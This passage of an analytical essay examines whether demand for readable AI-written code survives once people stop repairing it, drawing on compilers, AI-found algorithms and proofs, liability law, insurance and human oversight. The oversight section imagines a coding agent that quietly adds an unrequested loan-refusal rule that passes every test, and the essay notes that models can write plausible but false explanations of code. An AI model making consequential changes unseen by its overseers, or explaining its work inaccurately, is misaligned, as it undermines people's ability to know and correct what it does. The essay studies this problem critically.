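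Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan a more direct comparison in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*. They will have agents redo fixes that people made before 2021, then compare how easy the two versions are to maintain and how they change over successive releases. They expect the agents' code to be harder to maintain, but despite the paper's title, they have not yet published results. They will use automatic measures of code quality, though the common ones predicted little in the CodeThread experiments.

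### Falling repair, growing volume or cheaper checks

The evidence suggests reading declined mainly because there was more code than reviewers could keep up with. At the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers were no less likely to look at AI-written code than at similar human-written code, and the number of bug fixes went up. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, the gap in review rates disappeared after weighting by contributor. Osmani (2026) explains in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep up because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it, which is no longer true when agents write the code.

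Some programmers have stopped reading AI-written code even though they think stopping is unsafe. In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) says he decided to stop because he sees it as part of the tradeoff for speed that he had already accepted when he let AI write his code. Martin is only one programmer, but his decision is hard to explain if people stop reading only when the code no longer needs repair.

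Cheaper checks are probably part of the explanation too, especially for the teams that read least. StrongDM can afford tests that no company would have paid for a few years ago, and Bun already had an unusually thorough test suite. These teams might not have gone back to reading every line even with enough reviewers.

Future demand for readable code depends on which of these explanations is right. If people read less because repair has become rare, demand should keep falling as agents improve, as the claim predicts. If reviewers are short of time, readable code could become more valuable. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week and 60 changes to read, each of which takes 30 minutes. The reviewer can cover 20, but could cover 40 if clearer code halved the reading time. A company might pay for that in its payment system, where an undetected error is costly. It would have little reason to pay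 for readability in code it no longer intended to read, except in case a difficult repair came up.

If running checks now takes less effort than reading code, demand for readable code could fall even while the code still has many faults and reviewers have time to spare. Companies would then care more about whether people can understand the tests, since a badly chosen test can let a faulty program through. They would also have little reason to go back to reading the code if agents started producing less of it.

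Demand for readable code could disappear well before people stop repairing what agents produce. StrongDM still reserves "systems-level correction" for people, and engineers at OpenAI step in when Codex struggles, but neither team edits code by hand. The engineers change the instructions, tests or tools, and the agent writes the fix. This is still repair, as defined here, if it corrects a finished product. The engineers must understand what went wrong, but they may be able to learn that from a log, a video or a failed test instead of the code.

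## Compilers, discovered algorithms and machine-checked proofs

Software teams began to read less of their agents' code while people still had to correct it. Some other kinds of machine output came to need almost no human correction, which makes them a cleaner test. If people want readable output only so that they can repair it, they should have stopped asking for readability in these cases.

### Compilers

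IBM released its FORTRAN compiler, one of the first to be widely used, in 1957. John Backus, who led the project, recalled in *The History of FORTRAN I, II and III* (1978) that many programmers doubted a machine could produce code as efficient as theirs. His team feared that users would reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones.

Early users therefore had a reason to inspect the compiler's machine instructions for wasted steps. They also needed the instructions for debugging. When a program crashed, the computer might print the contents of its memory, and those numbers made sense only alongside the instructions. The instructions weren't easy to read, and Backus remembered that the compiler rearranged calculations in ways that astonished its builders.

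Most programmers stopped reading compiler output once compiled programs were fast enough and debugging tools could trace a crash to a line of the original code. Compilers still had bugs. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, found more than 325 previously unknown ones by testing C compilers with randomly generated programs. But ordinary programmers rarely run into such bugs, and those who do usually report them or rewrite the line that triggered them.

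Some specialists still read compiled code. Engineers do it to find out why an important calculation is slow. Cryptographers do it partly because a compiler may delete an instruction that wipes a password from memory. The rules of C allow this because the program never uses that memory again, but an attacker could then find the password there. For the most critical aircraft software, the DO-178C standard calls for extra checks on compiled instructions that developers can't trace back to their own code.

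Security researchers also read programs they will never repair, such as viruses, and some buy expensive tools that turn machine instructions into something easier to follow. This counts slightly against the strongest version of the claim, that markets reward readability only because of repair. However, these researchers are paying for help reading programs they already have, rather than paying extra for more readable programs.

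For most programmers, compilers fit the claim well, since demand for readable machine instructions mostly disappeared along with the need to work on them. But programmers gave up very little, because they kept the readable source code that the compiler translated. So the history of compilers doesn't show that people would be content with no readable version at all.

### GeneXus

GeneXus, a tool dating from the 1980s for building business software, took the same idea further. Its users described their business in a model that included the data they kept, the rules for each transaction and the reports they needed. GeneXus generated the whole application from that model in a language such as COBOL or Java. If a rule changed, users edited the model and regenerated the code. GeneXus could also reorganise the existing database to match.

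*The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (Di Santi, 2026) reports that developers did not read the generated code. This is a closer parallel to AI-written code than compiler output is, because people can read COBOL and Java. The developers could have inspected the program but apparently saw no need to.

GeneXus supports the claim that people want to be able to read what they have to change. Its users worked on the model, so only the model had to be clear. But Di Santi gives no survey of users, and the sources cited on GeneXus are the company's own technical papers. Some developers may have read the code when an application was slow. A company that wanted to stop using GeneXus would also have had to rebuild the application unless its programmers could understand the code.

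### How a language model differs from a compiler

A compiler works from a language definition, which specifies what nearly every valid program must do. If the compiled program does something else, the compiler is wrong, and fixing it helps everyone who uses it. A compiler also produces the same output from the same input, so years of use by millions of people are evidence about how it will handle the next program.

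A language model usually works from a description that leaves many details unspecified. Suppose a company asks for software that adds sales tax at 7.25%. The tax on a $2 order is 14.5 cents, which ordinary rounding makes 15 cents and banker's rounding, which rounds a half to the nearest even number, makes 14. A program using either rule does what the company asked, and a person may have to read the code or test this exact case to find out which rule it uses.

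Making the model deterministic would not solve this problem, because the model would still have to guess how to round. It would make the same guess every time it received the same request.

Di Santi tried to narrow the gap by writing out the specification in detail, including the use of banker's rounding. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna then wrote ten programs for pricing orders and ten for deciding who may access a system. It used LLVM's low-level language, which is much closer to machine instructions than to ordinary code. The model wrote each program from the specification alone, without seeing earlier attempts, and each passed more than 1,000 tests.

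With ten successes out of ten, the true failure rate for either task could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). The experiment didn't measure how often a program that passes the tests would need repair later, which is more important. Both programs were small and stored no data. Di Santi warns that an agent that rebuilds a larger system from scratch may lose track of how the old version stored its customers' records.

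In an earlier note, Di Santi found that an AI-written program in LLVM's language ran about 74 times as fast as a Python version of the same toy calculation. A company that insisted on Python for its readability would therefore give up a lot of speed. But readable languages such as C are also much faster than Python, so the company could avoid most of that loss and still have readable code.

Mechanical Orchard's *Maintainable for whom?*, a blog post from a company that modernises old software, considers whether thorough tests could let people treat AI-written code like compiler output. The post concedes that tests cover only what someone decided to test and that people still have to investigate failures. It also says that familiar-looking code helps auditors and new maintainers see what is happening. Some of that value would remain even if the code never failed. Auditors of compiled software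 can read the original program instead of the compiler's output, but a one-line prompt would tell them very little about what AI-written code does.

### AlphaDev's sorting routines

Google DeepMind's AlphaDev produced code so small that people could test it completely. It wrote assembly code, a text form of machine instructions, by playing a game in which each move added an instruction. It scored well if the program sorted numbers correctly and quickly. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reported improved routines for sorting very short lists. Larger sorting programs use these routines as building blocks.

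One of AlphaDev's improvements is easy to follow. The usual routine for sorting three numbers has a step that finds the smallest of A, B and C. An earlier step has already made sure that B is no larger than C, so the smallest must be A or B. AlphaDev left out the unnecessary comparison with C, which cut the routine from 18 instructions to 17.

The researchers then worked out what the routines for three, four and five numbers did and rewrote them in C++. The developers of LLVM's widely used standard C++ library adopted the rewritten routines. The new code was up to 70% faster on lists of five numbers and about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000.

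Fear of bugs doesn't explain the rewrite well, because five numbers can come in only 541 orders, including ties, and a computer can try them all in an instant. The rewrite also doesn't show that anyone valued readability for its own sake. Assembly code runs on only one family of processors, while the library has to work on many. Its maintainers also expect to change their code over the years, which counts as repair here. The AlphaDev case is therefore compatible with every version of the claim.

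### AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule

Google has been more explicit about why it wanted readable output from AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that uses language models to propose programs and keeps improving the ones that score best. One of its tasks was to help assign computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while its processors are half idle, the spare processing power is wasted, and memory can be wasted in the same way.

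Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, printed the rule it found, which takes up only a few lines of code. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing power that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score for that job is

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

A job that would use half the processing power and half the memory gets a score of −3. A job that would use half the processing power but a tenth of the memory gets −5.8, because the last term is large when the two shares are far apart. The rule therefore favours machines on which a job would use similar shares of processing power and memory. Google said that the rule had been in use for more than a year and recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

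Google had also considered a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but chose the rule partly because the rule was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Debugging is repair, but a company could want predictable behaviour even from a system that never failed, because engineers have to plan around it. This is some evidence against the strongest version of the claim.

However, the rule also performed better than the neural network, so Google gave up nothing to get readable code. A better test would be a neural network that recovered 0.8%. The extra 0.1% would be worth a lot of money at Google's scale, and nobody outside the company knows whether it would have given that up for readable code.

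AlphaEvolve also edited compiler-generated code, which people don't normally write or edit by hand. The code handled one step in running a large AI model, and AlphaEvolve made the main part of it 32% faster. Novikov and colleagues tested each change on random inputs, then had human experts confirm that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. So Google paid people to examine the code even though it had not asked for a readable version. For a single program that runs on a huge scale, this may well have been cheaper than getting a readable version.

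### Proofs that a computer has checked

A computer can check a mathematical proof in full when it is written as code in the programming language Lean. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from basic axioms. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the kernel has versions in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another.

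A proof can pass this check even if nobody understands it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude's help. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for a person to check. A day later, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean said it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in it.

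OpenAI had already released a large set of AI-written proofs on 6 October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results, and that most results took an average of about three hours of computation. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's higher claim that it had formalised 300 of the main results. The two counts may use different standards for completeness.

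In the first few days, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and repaired 14 others, by Leech and colleagues' count. Zvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. This is consistent with certified proofs almost never needing correction. But someone still has to read the statement of each theorem, because Lean can't check whether it matches the problem mathematicians wanted to solve. Nobody had confirmed that match for the new results when Leech and colleagues wrote.

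A certificate for a theorem also doesn't certify the paper that explains it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the expression is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof, but the written argument was still wrong.

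Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One step in the paper limits the size of a function using four more derivatives (rates of change) than the result contains, whereas the closest step in the Lean code needs five. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

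A mathematician who wants to learn from the result therefore has a certified version that is very hard to read and a more readable version without a certificate. Even the second, a 166-page paper, isn't very clear. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* notes that it contains little of the explanation that mathematicians usually give. After a computer has confirmed a theorem, somebody must still be willing to do the extra work of making the AI-written mathematics legible.

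### Whether mathematicians still want to understand

Many mathematicians say they want to understand a proof even when they are sure it is correct. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The declaration, which appeared three days after OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result, describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, similarly calls human understanding the product of mathematical work and proofs its residue.

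The October release drew a similar reaction. According to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, the independent advisory group OpenAI had consulted described the release as the beginning of a process of human understanding. Melissa Lee, a mathematician writing in Information Age, says that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He told her he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. She asks who should do the work of making sense of such papers.

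Some mathematicians want more than readable AI output, so clearer manuscripts might not satisfy them. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called for science centred on human understanding, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. It also objected to OpenAI doing the work at all. Peter Scholze, one of the 25 medallists, says in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that human understanding is the goal of mathematical research, and that he generally avoids reading AI-generated text.

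Other mathematicians are more relaxed about using results that nobody fully understands. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. He points to the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human-written proof runs to thousands of pages, too many for any one mathematician to absorb fully.

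72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reports that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, removed some technical difficulties from the work of the number theorist Dongryul Kim. Nobody had yet verified the proof, and Kim said he didn't know whether anyone understood it.

If repair meant only correcting errors, these reactions would be strong evidence that people want readable output for other reasons. They are weaker evidence here because repair also includes extending an output. Mathematicians often want to understand a proof so that they can use its ideas elsewhere, and the claim can explain that demand. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company's AI-generated disproof of a conjecture in geometry, published in May, had already inspired further work. Kim, however, needed only the statement of the theorem,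 so he could build on it without understanding the proof.

Some demand doesn't fit even this broad definition. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told the Financial Times that mathematics is largely a way to understand the universe and that knowing why something is true is essential, according to 72news.ru. A person who reads a proof out of curiosity and never adds to it is not repairing anything. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, hopes that research on understanding programs can help with AI proofs. His own research in the 1980s used recordings of programmers talking through maintenance tasks. Programmers mainly needed to understand software so they could do that work, whereas many mathematicians seek understanding for its own sake.

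It is less clear that anyone will pay for this understanding. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI-produced results, and people edited its paper on the Riemann zeta function to make it more readable, according to Free Press Journal. This is spending on readability, but OpenAI gave the manuscripts away and had just faced heavy criticism, so it may have been paying for goodwill. Mathematicians also have an interest in saying that human understanding matters, since their jobs depend on it.

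Commercial buyers seem to want guarantees more than understanding. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* reports that technology companies and investors see a large market in guarantees that chips or the software in aircraft and power stations will behave as specified. A chip maker that trusts such a guarantee may not care whether anyone can learn from the proof behind it. Universities and public funders pay for much of the understanding that mathematicians want, so mathematicians could keep wanting it without creating much of a market.

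### Which cases become famous

These cases are less representative than they look because of how they were selected. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372. According to Leech and colleagues, those 372 included 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems rank as the most important open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians had cared about some of them for decades, but they may not want to understand the proof of a minor technical result that they need only once.

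Compilers and GeneXus survived, but other code generators failed or disappeared, including many of the diagramming tools of the 1990s. Their users may have regretted depending on code they couldn't read. A history that covers only the successful tools makes it look safer to stop reading generated code than it was at the time.

The AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve examples have the opposite bias. DeepMind chose which discoveries to publicise, and a scheduling rule a few lines long makes a better announcement than a neural network that nobody can explain. Companies also use many systems that are hard to explain, such as spam filters, and few of their customers ask how they work. People rarely write about machine output that works well and goes unread, so the published cases probably exaggerate how often people want to read machine output.

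## Legal responsibility as a reason to keep output readable

Hardly anyone repairs compiled machine instructions by hand, yet a company that sells a program is still legally responsible if the program injures somebody. People might stop repairing AI-written software too, while companies remain liable for it. If that liability alone made companies pay for readable code, it would be false that markets reward readable AI output only while people must repair it.

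Liability gives a company a reason to care about harm its software does to outsiders, which it might otherwise ignore. But liability creates demand for readable code only if a company with readable code is better off than one with unreadable code and the same defects, records and insurance. Most current rules don't meet this condition, although European product liability law comes fairly close.

### European product liability

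The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product. People can claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product or has one designed, so a company can't avoid liability by having an AI write the code. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 set that date, and older summaries such as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* give 9 December.)

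A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. This standard concerns how the product behaves, so two programs that fail in the same way are equally defective, even if only one is readable. Readability matters more when the two sides try to prove what happened.

Suppose an AI-written program controls a home heating system, and a family believes a fault in it caused a fire. They must normally prove that the program was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. Once they have enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include code, test results and logs. The court can also require the manufacturer to present it in an "easily understandable manner" if the cost and effort are proportionate. If the manufacturer fails to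 disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the program was defective.

Even after disclosure, the technology may be so complex that the family finds it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its role in the fire. If so, and if they can show that whichever point they are struggling to prove is likely, the court must presume it, and the manufacturer must then rebut the presumption. Unreadable code makes a court more likely to find the difficulty excessive. It may also leave the manufacturer unable to show that the fire had another cause.

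Of these rules, this one gives companies the clearest legal reason to want readable code, even if the program has never needed a repair. But the family still has to show that a defect is likely, and the manufacturer can respond with other evidence. Logs showing that the boiler was off that night might settle the case without anyone reading the program.

A manufacturer probably couldn't avoid liability by arguing that nobody could have found a fault in unreadable code. The directive exempts a manufacturer that proves scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. But this refers to the objective state of knowledge, and the right test would usually reveal a fault in a heating program even if nobody could read its code.

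The directive also makes manufacturers liable for defects that result from missing safety updates, if supplying those updates is within their control. The right to compensation can last ten years, and a manufacturer can't exclude it by contract. A company therefore needs some way to understand and change its software long after selling it. This gives it a reason to keep the software maintainable, but an agent that could reliably supply the updates would meet the need as well as readable code would.

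### The AI Act, security rules and California's AB 316

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a kind of readability more directly. Providers must design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

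These duties don't depend on how often the system makes mistakes, so a provider must make the system somewhat readable even if nobody corrects a credit score. However, Article 14 concerns AI systems in use. A payroll program that follows fixed rules is usually not an AI system under the Act, even if a coding agent wrote every line, so the Act wouldn't require anyone to be able to read its code. For systems the Act does cover, a clear display and a stop button might satisfy much of the requirement, even if the user can't really oversee the system.

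The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to find, document and fix security flaws for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. They must also test their products regularly and keep a machine-readable list of the software components in them. If attackers are exploiting a flaw, the manufacturer must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about it and send a fuller notification within 72. Under the Act as adopted, the reporting duties began in September 2026 and most of the others apply from December 2027.

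Readable code would help an engineer who had 72 hours to work out what attackers were doing. But this demand is consistent with the claim, because fixing a security flaw is repair. If agents could find the flaws, fix them and describe them accurately, a manufacturer could comply without anyone reading the code.

Under California's AB 316, published in Public.law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts dates the rule to January 2026 and calls it narrow but targeted. An injured person still has to prove the rest of the case, often by showing that the defendant didn't use ordinary care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists lack of ordinary care as an existing ground for liability. The defendant can still argue that it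 couldn't have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it or that someone else was partly at fault.

Readable code might help with those arguments, but so might logs and test results. A company that can't blame the AI has a stronger reason to prevent harm and will look for the cheapest way to do so. It is also unclear how the rule applies to ordinary software that an AI wrote, because the plaintiff might have to allege that the coding agent, rather than the finished program, caused the harm.

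### Payment software and the Linux kernel

Private rules can be more specific about who reads what. Contracts with banks and card networks generally require businesses that handle card payments to follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). The standard requires a code review before custom software goes live. If people do the review, someone who knows about secure coding and didn't write the code must examine the changes, and a manager must approve them.

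But the standard also allows automated review, and it requires a second knowledgeable reader only for manual review. Its stated objective is to prevent attackers from exploiting flaws in the code. According to the standard, reviewing code is tiring and works best in small amounts, so a business whose agents write thousands of lines a day has a practical reason to automate the review. Such a business could meet the review requirement with code that no person can follow.

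The PCI Security Standards Council's non-binding *AI Principles* gives people a larger role. It advises against fully automating the process from writing software to releasing it, and against letting AI systems give management approval, since they can't accept responsibility. It also recommends that a single person be responsible for what an AI system does, and that logs record, where possible, the prompts and reasoning behind its output. But the guidance lets a manager approve some work in advance, such as a whole programme of software patches, and a manager who does this needs good logs much more than readable code.

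The Linux kernel project has the clearest rule in favour of legibility. The project requires a human sign-off, and its *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also requires contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit, so even bug-free code is unacceptable if its submitter can't follow it. Maintainers can ask for a fuller explanation to check that a contributor understands the code. If the contributor can't defend it, they may reject it without a detailed review.

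The Linux kernel project has kept the principle of human responsibility while changing other parts of its AI policy. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), developers agreed at a 2025 summit that human accountability was non-negotiable. In the first version of the policy, the project also asked for a tag naming the AI tool. A July 2026 patch on the kernel mailing list proposed removing the section on that tag, and that section is no longer in the policy.

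Kernel developers also repair the code, so the rule is weak evidence about the effect of responsibility alone. The guidelines also mention that reviewers' time is scarce, which would be a reason to demand clear contributions even if nobody were legally responsible for them. Companies that employ kernel developers pay for the work of following the rule because the maintainers decide what gets into Linux, whereas a typical buyer of business software needs no such approval.

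### What insurers ask for

A company can also insure against legal risk, but this may be getting harder for AI-written software. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three standard exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies. Their definition of generative AI expressly includes systems that create code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force. How widely insurers will use these exclusions is uncertain, and some may charge a higher premium instead.

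These exclusions apply however clear the code is, so a company wouldn't regain insurance cover by making its code readable. Without cover, though, it has more reason to prevent losses because it has to bear them itself.

Some insurers offer cover based on an audit. Fortune (2025) describes a scheme from the start-up AIUC in which auditors try to make AI agents fail, leak data or act dangerously, and safer systems can get better terms. This rewards software that behaves well in tests, whether or not its code is readable.

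According to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), insurers also ask for test records, evaluation results and descriptions of how people supervise the AI. An insurer may later treat these statements as warranties and use them to deny a claim. A company that told its insurer an engineer reviews every change, but let agents merge most of them without review, could lose its cover. It could avoid this by reviewing every change or by not telling the insurer that it does.

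Insurance may also give companies a reason to keep a human reader. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) notes that cover for professional errors generally requires an alleged wrongful act by the company. In an example from National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, an AI tool invents part of a patient's notes. If a doctor reads the notes and misses the error, the case is ordinary malpractice and the insurance should pay, but it is less clear that the policy applies if the notes trigger a prescription automatically.

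A software company might similarly be better insured if an engineer reads the code and misses a fault than if nobody reads it. It would then want code that an engineer can read, but it might not care how carefully the engineer reads it.

Legible code can also help the other side in a lawsuit. Proeve argues in *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that companies won't give insurers data they fear could be used against them, and the same fear might discourage a company from making its code easy to read. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems. Clients would have much more reason to pay for legible code if these organisations had to read it than if they relied on tests.

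### A lawsuit over a billing system

Suppose a broadband company with 50,000 customers uses a billing program that an AI wrote. When a customer changes plan mid-month, the program charges the full price of both plans. Over two years, 8,000 customers pay an average of $25 too much, or $200,000 in total. The customers' lawyers suspect the program has overcharged everyone, and they sue for $1 million.

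The European directive wouldn't help these customers, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use for work, but not an excessive bill by itself. It still allows them to sue under contract or negligence law. In a contract claim, the company generally owes the money because it charged more than the agreed price, whether or not anyone could have read the program. In California, the company also couldn't argue in its defence that the AI made the mistake autonomously.

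The dispute would then mostly be about how many bills were wrong. If an expert witness can follow the code, she can find the line that adds the price of the new plan without subtracting the unused part of the old one, and show that this line runs only when a customer changes plan. If she can't, she can recalculate all 1.2 million bills from the price list and the customers' records. That takes longer, but it works if the records are complete. If the company didn't keep past prices or the dates of plan changes, it might have to settle for much more than it owes.

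The table gives invented figures for what the company would spend on experts and excess settlement payments, on top of the $200,000 refund.

| Billing records | Code the expert can follow | Code the expert can't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Incomplete | $120,000 | $450,000 |

With complete records, readable code saves the company $30,000. If the chance of such a lawsuit is one in a thousand, that saving is worth only $30 in advance, less than the $100 that a unit of legibility cost in the economic model. With incomplete records, readable code saves $330,000 and is worth up to $330 in advance. But if the code is unreadable, keeping complete records saves $400,000. Most companies also need billing records for other purposes, so improving them would usually be the better investment.

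In a negligence claim, readable code could either help or hurt the company. The customers' expert might point to a clear line of code and argue that anyone who read it would have noticed the mistake. If the code is unreadable, she might argue that it was careless to bill 50,000 people with a program that nobody could check. A company that could show it had carefully reviewed readable code would have a good answer to both arguments. A company that paid for readable code but never reviewed it might only have made its carelessness easier to prove.

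### Explanations written after the fact

A company could wait until somebody sued to pay for legibility, just as it could wait until a program needed repair, and then have an AI explain or rewrite the program for the expert. If this cost $5,000 and each program had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a lawsuit, the expected cost would be $5 per program, compared with $100 per program for adding a unit of legibility to all of them.

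It is hard to show that a language model's explanation of a program is true, because the model can write a plausible but false one. ChatGPT's Lean proof similarly differed from the written argument that Bastounis and colleagues gave it. In a lawsuit, the company would also choose the model and its instructions, and could ask for ten explanations and show the court the most favourable.

According to the Linux news site LWN, the kernel developer David Hildenbrand fears that contributors who can't explain their code will just pass his questions to the tool that generated it. If the tool's answer is wrong, neither the contributor nor Hildenbrand may be able to tell without studying the code, which is the work the explanation was supposed to save.

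Some explanations are easy to check, though. If the AI explains that only customers who changed plan paid too much, the expert can run the original program on the other customers' bills and see whether the amounts are right. She can check every bill, because a lawsuit about past charges involves a fixed set of cases. This works only if the company kept the exact version of the program that produced each bill, along with its data and settings. If agents updated the program every day, the company would have to keep about 730 versions over two years.

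An explanation of how a heating program would behave in every possible situation is much harder to check, because rerunning past cases isn't enough. Engineers can sometimes prove that a rewritten program always does the same thing as the original, but this is difficult for large programs. A rewrite that accidentally removed the fault would also be misleading as evidence.

Tests can't show what people knew, either. In a negligence case, the court may want to know whether engineers saw a warning about plan changes and ignored it. An AI that analyses the code two years later can only guess. The company would need records from the time, such as its instructions to the agent, the test results and any reviewers' comments. Readable code wouldn't be enough on its own, since it rarely shows who looked at it.

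Relying on later explanations is riskiest for a manufacturer that must rebut a presumption under the European directive. The family's lawyers could ask another AI for a competing explanation of the heating program, and the judge might have only logs and tests to decide between the two. If those are inconclusive, the presumption stands and the manufacturer pays. Suppose that losing such a case costs $2 million and that readable code lowers the chance of losing by 20 percentage points. At one lawsuit per thousand programs, readable code would be worth $400 per program, enough to justify some spending on readability even if nobody ever repairs the software.

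## What human oversight loses when nobody reads the output

A lawsuit usually starts with visible harm, such as a fire or a wrong bill, but software can also do something its owners would want to know about without failing in any way they notice. A program that needs no correction may therefore still need oversight. Correction means finding and fixing the places where a program departs from what people asked for, while oversight also requires that people can find out what the program does, decide whether they want that, and stop or change it.

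### A lender with no bugs

Suppose coding agents maintain the software a lender uses to decide on personal loans. The lender's written policy sets minimum requirements for income, debts and payment history, and lets the software refuse applicants who meet them but seem too risky. The lender tells the agents to reduce losses and keep all 500 tests passing. One agent finds that people who have moved house at least twice in two years default more often than average, so it adds a rule that refuses them.

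Of the 100,000 people who apply each year, 3,000 meet the minimum requirements but have moved that often. About 9% of them would default, and the lender loses money on any group with a default rate above 8%, so refusing them slightly raises its profit. The other 2,730 or so would repay their loans. Some are nurses on short contracts or people who have left a violent partner.

The policy allows the rule, and the rule does what the lender asked for, so it isn't a bug. But nobody decided that moving house should count against people. If the managers knew about the rule, they might keep it or think it unfair, but they can't decide until they learn about it.

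| Check | What the lender would see | Does it reveal the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| The 500 existing tests | All of them pass | No |
| Figures for defaults and profit | Both improve | No |
| Approval rates for men and women | A small difference at most | Probably not |
| Individual complaints | Scattered refusals for "credit risk" | Only if someone looks for a pattern |
| The same application with a different number of moves | A different decision | Yes, if someone thinks of trying it |
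| Old and new versions run on last year's applications | About 3,000 different decisions | Yes, if someone asks what those applicants have in common |
| Reading the changed code | A line that refuses people who have moved twice | Yes, if the code is legible |

Removing the rule would count as repair, so the lender's human intervention rate is zero partly because nobody has looked. A low rate doesn't prove that people would want no changes.

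*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that a few AI models may, in effect, take over decisions that millions of different people used to make. That is one reason such rules matter more in software than in a person's head. If one loan officer distrusts people who move a lot, an applicant can try another officer, but a rule in the software applies to everyone. The paper also argues that legitimate authority requires the public to know why a system acted, so that people can judge whether they would agree to decisions that AI makes on their behalf. That argument fits a government agency better than a private lender, whose customers can go elsewhere unless the other lenders use the same software.

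### What happens to people's skills

Readable code would help the lender only if somebody there could still understand it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI help keeps developers from learning what they need to know to supervise AI. They gave 52 developers two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the library's main concepts.

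The developers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest for debugging, probably because the developers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own. It was smallest for reading code, the skill someone would need most to find an unwanted rule in a working program. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned the comparison between question types, so it is less reliable than the overall result.

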